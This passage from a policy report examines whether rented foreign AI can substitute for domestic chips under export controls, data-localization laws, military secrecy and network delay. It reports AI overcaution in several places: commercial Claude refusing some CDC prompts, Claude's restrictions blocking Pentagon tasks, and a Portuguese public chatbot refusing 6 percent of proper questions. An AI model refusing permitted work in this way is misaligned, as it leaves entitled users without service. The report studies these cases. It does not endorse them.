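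Among states under a US arms embargo, China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea cannot freely buy advanced chips, rent large amounts of American computing power or obtain accounts with the main American model providers. China has a partial exception. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The US government has become more willing to consider allowing sales of some chips to China, while making it harder for China to rent chips abroad. As a group, these countries cannot replace the chips they are denied with American services.

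Companies in Libya, Sudan, Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe can use hosted models and rent moderate amounts of computing power, which is probably all that most of them could use at present. They would reach the limit on how much they can rent only if they tried to build a large AI industry on rented chips.

States that need a chip licence but face no embargo have the widest choice of substitutes. They include the five countries named in November, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Companies in these states can buy hosted models, and the new limit on renting applies only to those with owners in an embargoed state. If foreign AI fails to replace domestic chips in these countries, a lack of permission is unlikely to be the reason.

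Most other states, including Poland and India, now need no licence for chips, so their companies can choose between buying and renting based on price and convenience. Companies with Chinese owners are the exception, because both the Bureau and Anthropic consider who owns a company as well as where it operates.

Defenders of the controls answer the Chinese case by saying that Washington means to stop its rivals from both buying chips and renting them. A ban on selling chips to Chinese developers achieves little if they can rent the same chips in Malaysia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), this is the purpose, and the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". The threshold fits that account, since it exempts small users and most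 countries have no companies that it covers.

The reply works as a defence of consistency, but it also means that nobody can defend the controls on China by saying that China can rent compute instead. It does not cover a hospital in Iran or a school in Cuba, which lose access to American models along with their governments even though neither was going to train a model. For everyone else, the reply depends on which group their country is in, which can change quickly. Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil moved into the licensed group within three days of the Bureau's announcement, before the public could comment.

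## Data-localization laws

A country's data-localization law can forbid a hospital there from buying foreign cloud or API access, even when the provider is allowed and willing to sell it. If the law covers processing as well as storage, the hospital cannot use a model that runs abroad to process the data covered by the law, so it needs chips in its own country.

### What one request sends abroad

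Each step in using a foreign AI model can trigger a different legal duty. Suppose a hospital uses one to summarise a patient's file. Its software encrypts a prompt, along with letters and test results, and sends it to the provider. The provider's server has to decrypt the file because commercial models work on readable text, so for a few seconds the patient's history is readable in the memory of chips in another country. The server then sends back the summary.

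| Part of the request | Where it is | Duty it can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and attached documents | Leave the hospital for the provider's data centre | Medical secrecy; limits on sending health data abroad |
| Working copy in the chips' memory | The provider's data centre, for seconds | A ban on processing outside the country |
| Summary | Produced abroad, then saved at the hospital | A duty to keep medical records at home |
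| Logs of who asked what, and when | The provider's systems, possibly in a third country | A ban on storage abroad; limits on how long anyone may keep the data |
| Retained copies, such as uploaded files and backups | The provider's systems | A ban on storage abroad; duties to delete |

A foreign AI provider can agree by contract not to store a customer's data, which eliminates most logs and retained copies, but it must still process the data to answer a request. Laws against storing data abroad are therefore much easier for the provider to comply with than laws against processing it abroad.

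Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store payment data only in India, but its 2019 guidance lets them process the data abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. They could therefore, in principle, use an AI model hosted abroad if its provider kept no copies of the data.

### Four kinds of rule

The lightest data-localization rules require only that a copy of the data be kept in the country. Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company may keep its accounting records abroad as long as a copy stays in the United Kingdom, according to the OECD study *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023). Such a rule does not stop the company from sending those records to a foreign AI model.

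A second kind of rule allows data transfers abroad under certain conditions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data may go to a country with an "adequacy decision", a finding by the European Commission that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. One such decision covers American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. For other destinations, the sender usually needs safeguards such as a standard contract.

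China's conditions are much harder to meet. An organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad any "important data", a loosely defined category, or sensitive personal data on 10,000 people within a year. A hospital that sent the files of 30 new patients a day to a foreign model would reach that threshold in eleven months. It would then have to assess the risks itself, apply through the provincial regulator and wait for the national regulator to decide. China relaxed its transfer rules in March 2024 but kept the 10,000-person threshold for sensitive data. Letting somebody abroad view or retrieve data on a Chinese server also counts as a transfer, so the hospital could not avoid the rule by keeping the files in China and giving the foreign provider a login.

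The third kind requires data to be processed in the country. Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to manage, process and store their data in Indonesia, unless a government authority decides that the storage technology is not available there. Because the exception concerns storage, a ministry that lacked AI chips could not be sure of using it. Del Giovane and colleagues describe the regulation as covering all data, but its Article 21 lets private operators handle data abroad if Indonesian authorities can still supervise them.

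Australia applies a similar rule to its national electronic health record system. The system's operator may hold or process records abroad only if they contain no personal or identifying information. Patients and their registered healthcare providers can still open a record while travelling.

The strictest rules require data to be processed domestically by a provider that foreign governments cannot compel. France's cybersecurity agency awards the SecNumCloud label to cloud services that meet its security standard, which since 2022 has also required protection from non-European law. A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies to use services with such protection for especially sensitive data.

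The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would bring a graded version of this idea to the whole EU. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and in mid-November the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members, still classed it as legislation in progress. The act would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels:

- Level 1: the provider is established in the EU and stores and processes all data there. It can certify this itself, as the law firm William Fry's *Cloud Computing, AI and EU Cloud Control* explains.
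- Level 2: an independent auditor also checks the provider, which must meet conditions on its staff and on using data to train AI.
- Level 3: no country outside the EU controls the provider. The Commission could exempt providers from a country that has an adequacy decision, cannot force them to disrupt service and keeps its own market open to European clouds.
- Level 4: the ban on foreign control has no exemption, and the provider must show effective control over all its software, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

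Public bodies would have to use at least level 1, and those whose work helps preserve public order would need level 2 or above. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) estimates that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would fall under level 1. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* puts about a fifth of public-sector workloads at level 2, which leaves roughly a tenth for the top two levels. An American company could still serve most of the European public sector, but even at level 1 it would normally have to do so from data centres in Europe rather than the United States.

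### How many such laws exist

The OECD's latest full count of data-localization measures dates from early 2023, and a March 2026 report from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, still cites it (DCO, 2026). The OECD drew on two databases of digital trade rules, an earlier study, and its own searches. It counted only explicit requirements to store or process data within a country. This excludes the GDPR, although its conditions for transferring data abroad may also lead companies to keep data in Europe.

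An OECD count found 92 data-localization measures in 39 countries in 2021. A later count found 96 measures in force in 40 countries, about half of them dating from after 2015, and four more in draft. The total was therefore growing slowly by then.

For AI, the type of rule matters more than the number of rules. More than two-thirds of the measures both required domestic storage and banned transfers abroad, and a hospital or bank under such a measure cannot use a model that runs in another country. This type made up 91 percent of measures in countries outside the OECD, compared with 35 percent in member countries. Most excluded states are outside the OECD, so the states with the least access to chips are also more likely to have laws that make remote access a poor substitute for domestic chips.

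About a third of the measures apply across the whole economy, 16 percent to finance and payments, 14 percent to the public sector and 11 percent to telecommunications. Rules are strictest for health and government data in rich and poor countries alike.

The count is a rough guide to how much AI use these laws block, because it gives a rule on gambling records the same weight as one on all personal data. Most countries have no measure on the list, but an ordinary medical-secrecy law may have the same effect on a hospital as a localization law. A newer OECD paper, *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data* (López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz, 2025), lists 124 measures. That total includes open-data initiatives and other safeguards that can help data cross borders, so comparing it with the earlier count does not show a trend.

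### Why location does not settle jurisdiction

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control," wherever it is stored, when American authorities present a valid warrant or other legal order. Investigators still need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages, and providers can contest some orders in court.

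An American company that processes Indonesian government data in Jakarta complies with the Indonesian rule on location but still has to answer an American warrant. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localization, which is control over where data is located, from data sovereignty, which is legal and practical control over both the data and the technology that handles it. A state can have data localization while foreign companies still supply its cloud software and models.

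The big American cloud companies sell "sovereign" versions of their services to calm such worries. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to compensate customers if the companies disclose data in breach of the GDPR, and to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), interprets these promises as an implicit admission that the companies remain exposed to US law. In its proposal, the European Commission also took the view that the sovereign services remain exposed.

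How much this exposure matters depends on the user. American investigators will rarely want the file of a patient in Surabaya, so a hospital may reasonably accept the risk. A central bank or tax authority has more reason to worry, and classified work has its own stricter rules. Using a Chinese provider doesn't avoid the problem, since Chinese law can also compel companies to share data.

### Workarounds, and which of them need chips at home

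Hospitals and governments can use foreign AI under these laws in several ways. Two of these still require AI chips inside the country or, for a European state, at least inside the EU.

| Workaround | Meets a rule that processing must happen at home? | Protects data from a US order? | Needs AI chips at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider with a local data centre | Yes | No | Yes |
| Local company running American cloud software | Yes | Largely | Yes |
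| Removing personal data before sending | Only if the rule covers personal data alone | In part | No |
| Confidential computing abroad | Usually not | Yes, if the shield holds | No |
| Data embassy | Only if home law accepts it | Only if no American company runs it | No |

A local data centre is the simplest solution where one exists. OpenAI, for example, offers customers in Europe and parts of Asia storage and processing in their own region. But the Oxford census of 2025 found that the major clouds had AI chips for rent in only 33 countries. Elsewhere, a hospital under a strict localization law has to either wait for a provider to build a data centre in the country or get its own chips.

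Localization laws create a need for domestic compute, but the need is small for routine inference on regulated data. If a country had 300 hospitals and each summarised 1,000 files a day, at 10,000 tokens a file, they would process three billion tokens a day. About 50 H100s could handle that with an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters, if each chip ran at 10 percent of its rated speed. Even several times that number, to cover busy hours and breakdowns, would have fitted within the orders of up to 1,700 chips that the Diffusion Framework exempted from licensing.

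Having a local company run the cloud also addresses the CLOUD Act, because the American company supplying the technology does not hold the data and so has little to hand over. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of French telecom and IT companies, uses Microsoft's. Both have sought the SecNumCloud label. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate infrastructure and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection to be narrower.

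Even a cloud that is safe from American warrants depends on American chips. Irion criticises the proposed European act for assessing a provider's software but not its hardware. A European cloud could reach the top level of sovereignty and still need Nvidia to supply its next generation of equipment.

A hospital can remove personal data from its files without domestic AI chips. Its software replaces names, addresses and record numbers with codes, sends the altered file abroad to be summarized, and puts the names back into the summary. This would suit a rule like Australia's, which concerns identifying information. It works less well for free text, where a rare disease, a profession and the date of an accident may together identify somebody, and deleting them can spoil the summary. Under the GDPR, coded data generally remains personal data for the hospital that holds the key. The method also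 doesn't help a bank or ministry if the law restricts its business records or "important data", which need not be about people.

Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data from the machine's operator. The processor runs the job in a sealed area and encrypts the memory it uses, so the operator's staff see only scrambled data. Before sending anything, the hospital's software requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the program running in the sealed area. If the statement matches what the hospital expects, the software sends the file in a form that only that area can decrypt. Nvidia has built this feature into its AI chips since the H100.

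If confidential computing works as intended, an American provider that receives a warrant has no readable data to hand over. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker, whose signature is used to verify the protection, and researchers with physical access to machines have broken such protections before. Providers also have a reason for caution, because misuse is harder to detect when they cannot read prompts. Confidential computing may help a hospital satisfy a regulator that allows transfers with safeguards, but using it does not satisfy a rule that processing must take place within the country, because the data still crosses the border.

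Keeping the encryption keys at home gives limited protection when a cloud model has to read the data. Microsoft lets customers hold the keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time, which makes stored files unreadable to the company. But to get a summary, the hospital has to unlock the file for the model, which makes the text readable on the provider's machines unless the sealed hardware is in use.

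A data embassy is a set of servers abroad that remain under the home state's law. Estonia made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017 and keeps backups of important state registers there. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, much as with an ordinary embassy. A state short of chips could similarly place AI servers in a country that can import chips freely.

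The host state's promise to protect a data embassy binds only the host, so an American company operating the servers would still have to obey American orders. The home state would also have to change any law that requires processing on its own territory. Estonia's data embassy was built for storage and backup, and states have much less experience running hospitals or tax offices on such servers every day.

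### Whether a state could waive its own rules

Defenders of chip limits can answer that the excluded state chooses its own localization rules. If Indonesia wants its ministries to use a model hosted in Singapore, it can change its regulation.

Some states have relaxed their localization rules or allow exceptions. Denmark required companies to keep their bookkeeping records in the country until 2015, and now requires only that the authorities have access to them. Ukraine amended its law days before the Russian invasion of February 2022 so that government data could move to foreign clouds. Brazil lets its banks use cloud services abroad if its central bank has an information-sharing agreement with the foreign supervisor and the bank has a plan for the end of the contract. By 2022, 32 countries had signed trade agreements that ban localization, with exceptions. The proposed European act would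 let a public body buy an unapproved service if no approved one would do and no comparable one existed, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much.

Japan's economy ministry, METI, also lists access for regulators, national security and the growth of domestic digital industry as motives for these laws, alongside privacy. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a government may cite cybersecurity when its real aim is to protect local companies. In a survey by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, over 70 percent of responding businesses were doubtful or unsure that localization served aims such as privacy, security or innovation. The businesses also estimated that it raises the cost of managing data by 15 to 55 percent. Because they bear that cost, their doubts about the benefits to patients deserve less weight than their cost estimates.

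The objection is weakest for medical secrecy. Hospitals owe that duty to their patients, and a government that waives it exposes patients to a risk they never agreed to. A 2025 US Justice Department rule restricts deals that would give companies in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans. The United States, as a supplier of cloud and AI services, can therefore hardly dismiss similar rules elsewhere as protectionism.

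The OECD's *Data localisation trends and challenges* recommends a proportionality test, which asks whether a rule restricts data more than its purpose requires. A rule that keeps identifiable patient records under the authority of home courts can pass, at least where no foreign safeguard gives similar protection. A ban on sending a shop's stock lists abroad would probably fail, and the state would be mostly to blame for the AI services the shop lost because of it.

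Where a localization rule is justified, the chip limit causes at least part of the loss. A state without enough chips must either let its patients' records leave the country or forgo using AI on them. The Diffusion Framework would have softened that choice for capped countries, because approved American clouds could have built data centres there and small chip orders would not have needed a licence. Embargoed states would have had neither option. The choice is also harder for a state that wants protection from American warrants, since an American cloud on its soil will not provide it and a local company would need the chips.

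## Government and military uses

A ministry that can legally send data abroad may still be unable to use a foreign-hosted AI model for some of its work, because the work is secret, runs on a network with no outside connection, or breaks the provider's rules. These obstacles hardly affect a passport office, but they rule out such models for most of an intelligence service's work.

### Five kinds of state work

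| State work | Can a foreign hosted model do it? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Public information services | Yes | Few, since the material is already public |
| Tax and welfare records | Often, if the law allows it | Data localization, foreign warrants |
| Critical infrastructure | Office work yes, control systems mostly no | Disconnected networks, sensitive network plans, harm from an outage |
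| Policing | Routine paperwork yes, some investigations no | Secrecy, providers' bans on surveillance |
| Classified military and intelligence work | Rarely | Secrecy, disconnected networks, providers' rules on weapons and surveillance |

A chatbot that explains how to renew a passport uses pages the government has already published, and people can still read those pages if the chatbot fails. Tax and welfare offices, which hold confidential records on almost everyone, can use a foreign model where data law permits, though the CLOUD Act still applies to an American provider.

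A power company can use a hosted model for billing but often can't use one in its control room, because operators keep the systems that switch circuits on and off away from the internet to protect them from attack. The company may also be unwilling to send a plan of its network abroad, since it would show an attacker where to strike.

A police force can use a hosted model to translate a witness statement if its secrecy rules allow that. Using one to analyse the phone records of a whole city is riskier, because the provider may cut off the service even if the police consider the work lawful. Microsoft's standard terms, for example, forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company itself decides when a customer has broken them.

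Governments classify information by sensitivity and can use commercial services for the less sensitive levels. In June 2025, US agencies cleared Anthropic's Claude for their most sensitive unclassified data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The company also holds a Top Secret clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. Such a clearance would usually be much harder for a foreign company to get.

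### Air-gapped systems

Armies and intelligence services do much of their secret work on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Staff move data and software into these systems on physical media or through tightly controlled one-way links. A hosted model cannot serve an air-gapped system, because every request would have to leave the system for the provider's data centre.

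The state can still use a foreign model by copying the weights into the system and running them on chips there. This requires domestic compute, so it does not support the claim that remote access can replace it.

The number of chips needed depends on the model. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, fits on a single card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, storing the weights alone would take 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper on AI export controls and cyber security (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

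Developers of closed models rarely share their weights, so most armies would have to use open-weight models. Since March 2025, however, the US military has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The district court found it undisputed that once Anthropic delivers these models, it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change a model or shut it down. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

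The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block activity Anthropic considers harmful. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public-health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to adapt the service to its mission. A foreign health ministry with an ordinary API account would face the same safeguards and probably have less influence over the company.

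### A public chatbot on ten local chips

For simple public services, a state may not need a foreign provider. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built an alternative to the chatbot on Portugal's national portal, gov.pt. A large technology company supplies the official chatbot, which launched in January 2025 and covers more than 2,300 public services.

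The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from the portal into a searchable database. The system first checks whether a user's question concerns public services. If so, it retrieves up to three relevant pages, and the model writes an answer from them. The model is Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 with further training in Portuguese.

They tested both chatbots with 146 short questions and a wordier version of each. Another AI model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored the match from 0 to 5.

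| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieved pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without retrieved pages | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieved pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system roughly matched the commercial one. It also declined 98 percent of a set of improper questions, compared with 100 percent for the official chatbot. Its main fault was excessive caution, as it refused to answer 6 percent of the proper questions because it wrongly treated them as outside its subject.

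The researchers ran the load tests on one machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips. With 100 people using the large model at once, 95 percent received a reply of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, within 30 seconds. With 500 users, the wait rose to 89 seconds. The small model served 500 users within 15 seconds, but its answers were much worse. Branco and colleagues conclude that costs are "comfortably within reach" of public agencies, though they give no prices. Ten such chips cost on the order of $100,000, and an agency would also have to pay for the server, power and staff.

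The AI judge that scored the comparison was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Gervásio 70B was made, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. With 146 questions, the gaps between the two leading systems are too small to show that either is better. The chatbot only explains published information and does not open anyone's tax file or decide who gets a benefit.

The experiment still shows that public information services need few chips, so a state could run them even under a strict limit on chip purchases. An embargoed state would have more trouble copying the experiment, because US chip controls have covered the L40 since October 2023.

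### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions of a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

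Smith added that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's data but had examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which contained information about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. A customer that hides the content of its work from a provider can therefore still lose the service because of what the provider learns from its own records.

The unit had time to react. It apparently moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to *The Guardian*'s account in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The withdrawal was therefore disruptive but probably not crippling. It would have caused much more trouble for a customer that only one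 provider was willing to serve.

The case also shows that intelligence services do some of their sensitive work outside air-gapped systems. This unit used a foreign cloud for a very large archive, presumably because it was convenient. A provider's power to object can protect people who have no say in the contract, in this case the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded. A government that runs surveillance on its own chips is not subject to that check, and a supplier state may reasonably see this as a reason not to sell it the chips.

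### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a domestic supplier's influence over the US military. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets on its own. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

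Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts treated them differently. One covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In August the district court in California set aside the designation under that law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge pointed out that a day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator still wrote to the company that "we are very close here".

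The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old ones.

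Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts. The industry association CCIA agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security threat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's caution, arguing that a military cannot plan around a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request.

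### What other governments can infer

If the Pentagon distrusts an American supplier, a defence ministry in India or Malaysia seems to have more reason to distrust one. Its position as an API customer would be weaker than the Pentagon's on almost every point.

| | The Pentagon, using Claude Gov | A foreign ministry, using an API |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon's cloud providers and contractors | The provider |
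| Can the provider read the prompts? | No | Technically yes, unless sealed hardware prevents it |
| Can the provider change or end the service at once? | No | Yes |
| Who tests a new version before use? | The Pentagon and its cloud providers | The provider, unless it gives customers time to do so |
| Power over the provider | Contracts, US courts, emergency powers | A commercial contract |

Any customer of a closed model faces the prospect of new restrictions from its provider, whatever the Pentagon's motives for the designation were. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer described the main problem at the appeal hearing as trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines". The designation itself may reveal little about real danger. If the California court is right, the Pentagon was retaliating against a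 critic, and other governments should not treat its stated fears as a security assessment.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs US national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend the same policy to states that depend on American AI.

Despite its distrust, the Pentagon did not build its own model, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Civilian agencies also switched quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. A second supplier may therefore be enough protection for office work. It protects a foreign government less, because the other leading closed models also come from American companies, and a single order from Washington could apply to all of them.

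Local chips would only partly solve the problem that worried the appeals court. They prevent the supplier from reading prompts or ending the service, but the model still behaves as its developer trained it to. An open-weight model helps more, because the state can test it indefinitely, retrain it and keep the same version. A military that wants independence from its supplier therefore needs to control both the chips and the model. The inference from the Pentagon case is strong for such a military but much weaker for users like the passport office.

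### Frontier models and cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. Attackers already use capable models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

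Open-weight models are also improving as hacking tools. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, a simulated company network to break into, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven.

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws first. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database software, and developers fixed it before attackers used it. A country without frontier models could face attackers who have them or can steal access to them. The withdrawal of June 2026 showed that the US government can cut off allies' access to these models.

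The paper cautions, however, that basic security failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, still account for most successful intrusions, and that a poor state would probably gain more from fixing these than from training models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that attention to frontier models may distract governments from phishing and weak authentication. Much defensive work, including sorting through logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. Much of the evidence about attacks also comes from one company's reports on the misuse of its own product. Losing access to frontier models is therefore mostly a future danger, though it grows as the models improve.

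Domestic chips are a poor replacement for remote access to the best closed models, because a state cannot run those models itself even with a large data centre. Most states can therefore get the strongest defence only through remote access. A state with its own chips can run an open-weight model as a fallback, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights locally and regularly test switching to it.

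### Where military and civilian uses overlap

Most of these failures need not weaken the case for chip limits. The narrowness argument is that ordinary economic uses will survive the limits, and military targeting is not an ordinary economic use. If a supplier state fears that a rival will use AI for cyberattacks or mass surveillance, the rival's inability to do classified work on rented models is part of what the limits are meant to achieve.

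This reply is convincing for states that the supplier regards as military threats. It is less convincing for Poland, which would have faced a ceiling under the Diffusion Framework even though the United States is bound by treaty to help defend it. The reply also depends on officials being able to separate military needs from civilian ones, which is difficult for the institutions in the middle of the range.

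Hospitals, power grids and tax offices are civilian, but hostile states and criminals attack them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government. A power company that wants to prevent a similar attack may ask a model to find exploitable flaws in its control software. An attacker would make the same request, so a provider that blocks the attacker may also block the company. Some developers now place fewer restrictions on vetted users, as OpenAI does with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A utility in an excluded state would then need a foreign company to judge it trustworthy.

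The overlap also gives suppliers a legitimate reason to worry about selling chips for civilian use. Sixty-four H100s are far too few to train a frontier model, but they could run a strong open-weight model for a country's hospitals and tax office. The same machines could analyse intercepted phone calls for its army, and the supplier would have no reliable way to detect this.

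## Delay and network failures

Even if a hospital may lawfully use a foreign AI service, the service is little help if its answers arrive too late or the connection fails. Domestic data centres reduce delay because data travels a shorter distance, but for most uses the difference is too small to notice. Cable failures are a bigger problem, especially for countries with few cables, though power cuts can be just as disruptive to AI hosted at home.

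### How much time distance adds

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The request and the answer each travel the length of the cable, so every 100 km of cable adds about one millisecond to the round trip, however fast the computers at either end are.

The user also waits for the model to read the request and then to write the answer, one token at a time:

response time = (round trips × time per round trip) + time to the first token + (length of the answer ÷ generation speed)

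A request over an open connection takes one round trip, and setting up a new secure connection usually takes two more. Providers send tokens as the model produces them, so distance adds this delay once per answer rather than once per token.

If the data centre is 10,000 km away by cable, roughly the distance from Nairobi to London with some detours, the round trip takes at least 100 milliseconds. A model that takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 500 tokens at 100 a second would deliver the answer in 5.5 seconds from a nearby data centre and 5.6 seconds from the distant one. The table applies the same assumptions to other uses.

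| Use | Time without the distance | Added by 10,000 km | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer of 500 tokens | 5.5 s | 0.1 s | 2% |
| Agent making 200 calls in sequence, 500 tokens each | 18 min 20 s | 20 s | 2% |
| The same agent, 50 tokens per call | 3 min 20 s | 20 s | 10% |
| Start of a spoken reply | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 20% |
| Control signal due within 20 ms | 0.02 s at most | 0.1 s | Five times the limit |

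Measurements from 2026 suggest that these assumptions overstate the importance of distance. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports speeds of 55 to 69 tokens a second for that model, depending on its settings. At its lowest effort setting, the model took 2.27 seconds to begin its answer, so a 500-token answer would take about 11 seconds and the extra 100 milliseconds would add less than 1 percent.

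The research group Epoch AI timed several models with their reasoning switched off. With prompts of about 50,000 tokens, the first token took 1.32 seconds from GPT-6 Sol and 2.34 seconds from GPT-6.1 Sol. Extending the group's curves to very short prompts gives a wait of roughly half a second for the fastest models, which matches the example. The wait can be far longer with reasoning on. The top model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* took 198 seconds to begin its answer.

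The same model took 41.5 minutes on average to complete a benchmark task. If such a task needed 200 calls across 10,000 km, distance would add about 20 seconds, or less than 1 percent. The same delay would add about a fifth to the average time of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model that took 1.6 minutes. A developer can avoid most of this delay by running the agent's software next to the model, so that only the task and the result cross the ocean. That works less well if the agent has to keep fetching files from the user's network.

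### Queues can matter more than distance

When a data centre is busy, requests wait for a free chip. Martin and Dogar (2026) measured this delay on Amazon's cloud in *WANSpec*. They sent very short prompts from seven regions to a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, in six regions, with 40 requests every 15 minutes for three days. They ran the experiment in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and collected over 900,000 timings.

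The typical delay grew with distance, as the formula predicts. But for users in London, Virginia and Oregon, the delay exceeded by only the slowest 5 percent of requests was lowest when they used a data centre on another continent. The time to open a network connection stayed steady throughout, so the slowest requests were probably waiting for chips, although outsiders cannot see inside Amazon's system to confirm this.

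A national data centre with a few hundred chips could easily have longer queues than a large foreign one. Its users would mostly be awake at the same time, while a cloud company can spread demand over several time zones.

### Speech, search and machines

People usually answer each other in conversation within a few hundred milliseconds, so a spoken AI service has to respond quickly. If the service is hosted abroad, the network delay adds to the model's processing time. International phone calls work well enough over the same distances, but they don't include that processing time.

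*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that speech services for farmers struggled to answer consistently in under five seconds. Each answer needed at least four model calls: to recognise the speech, translate it, work out a reply and speak it. Even if each call crossed 10,000 km separately, distance would account for only 0.4 seconds of the delay.

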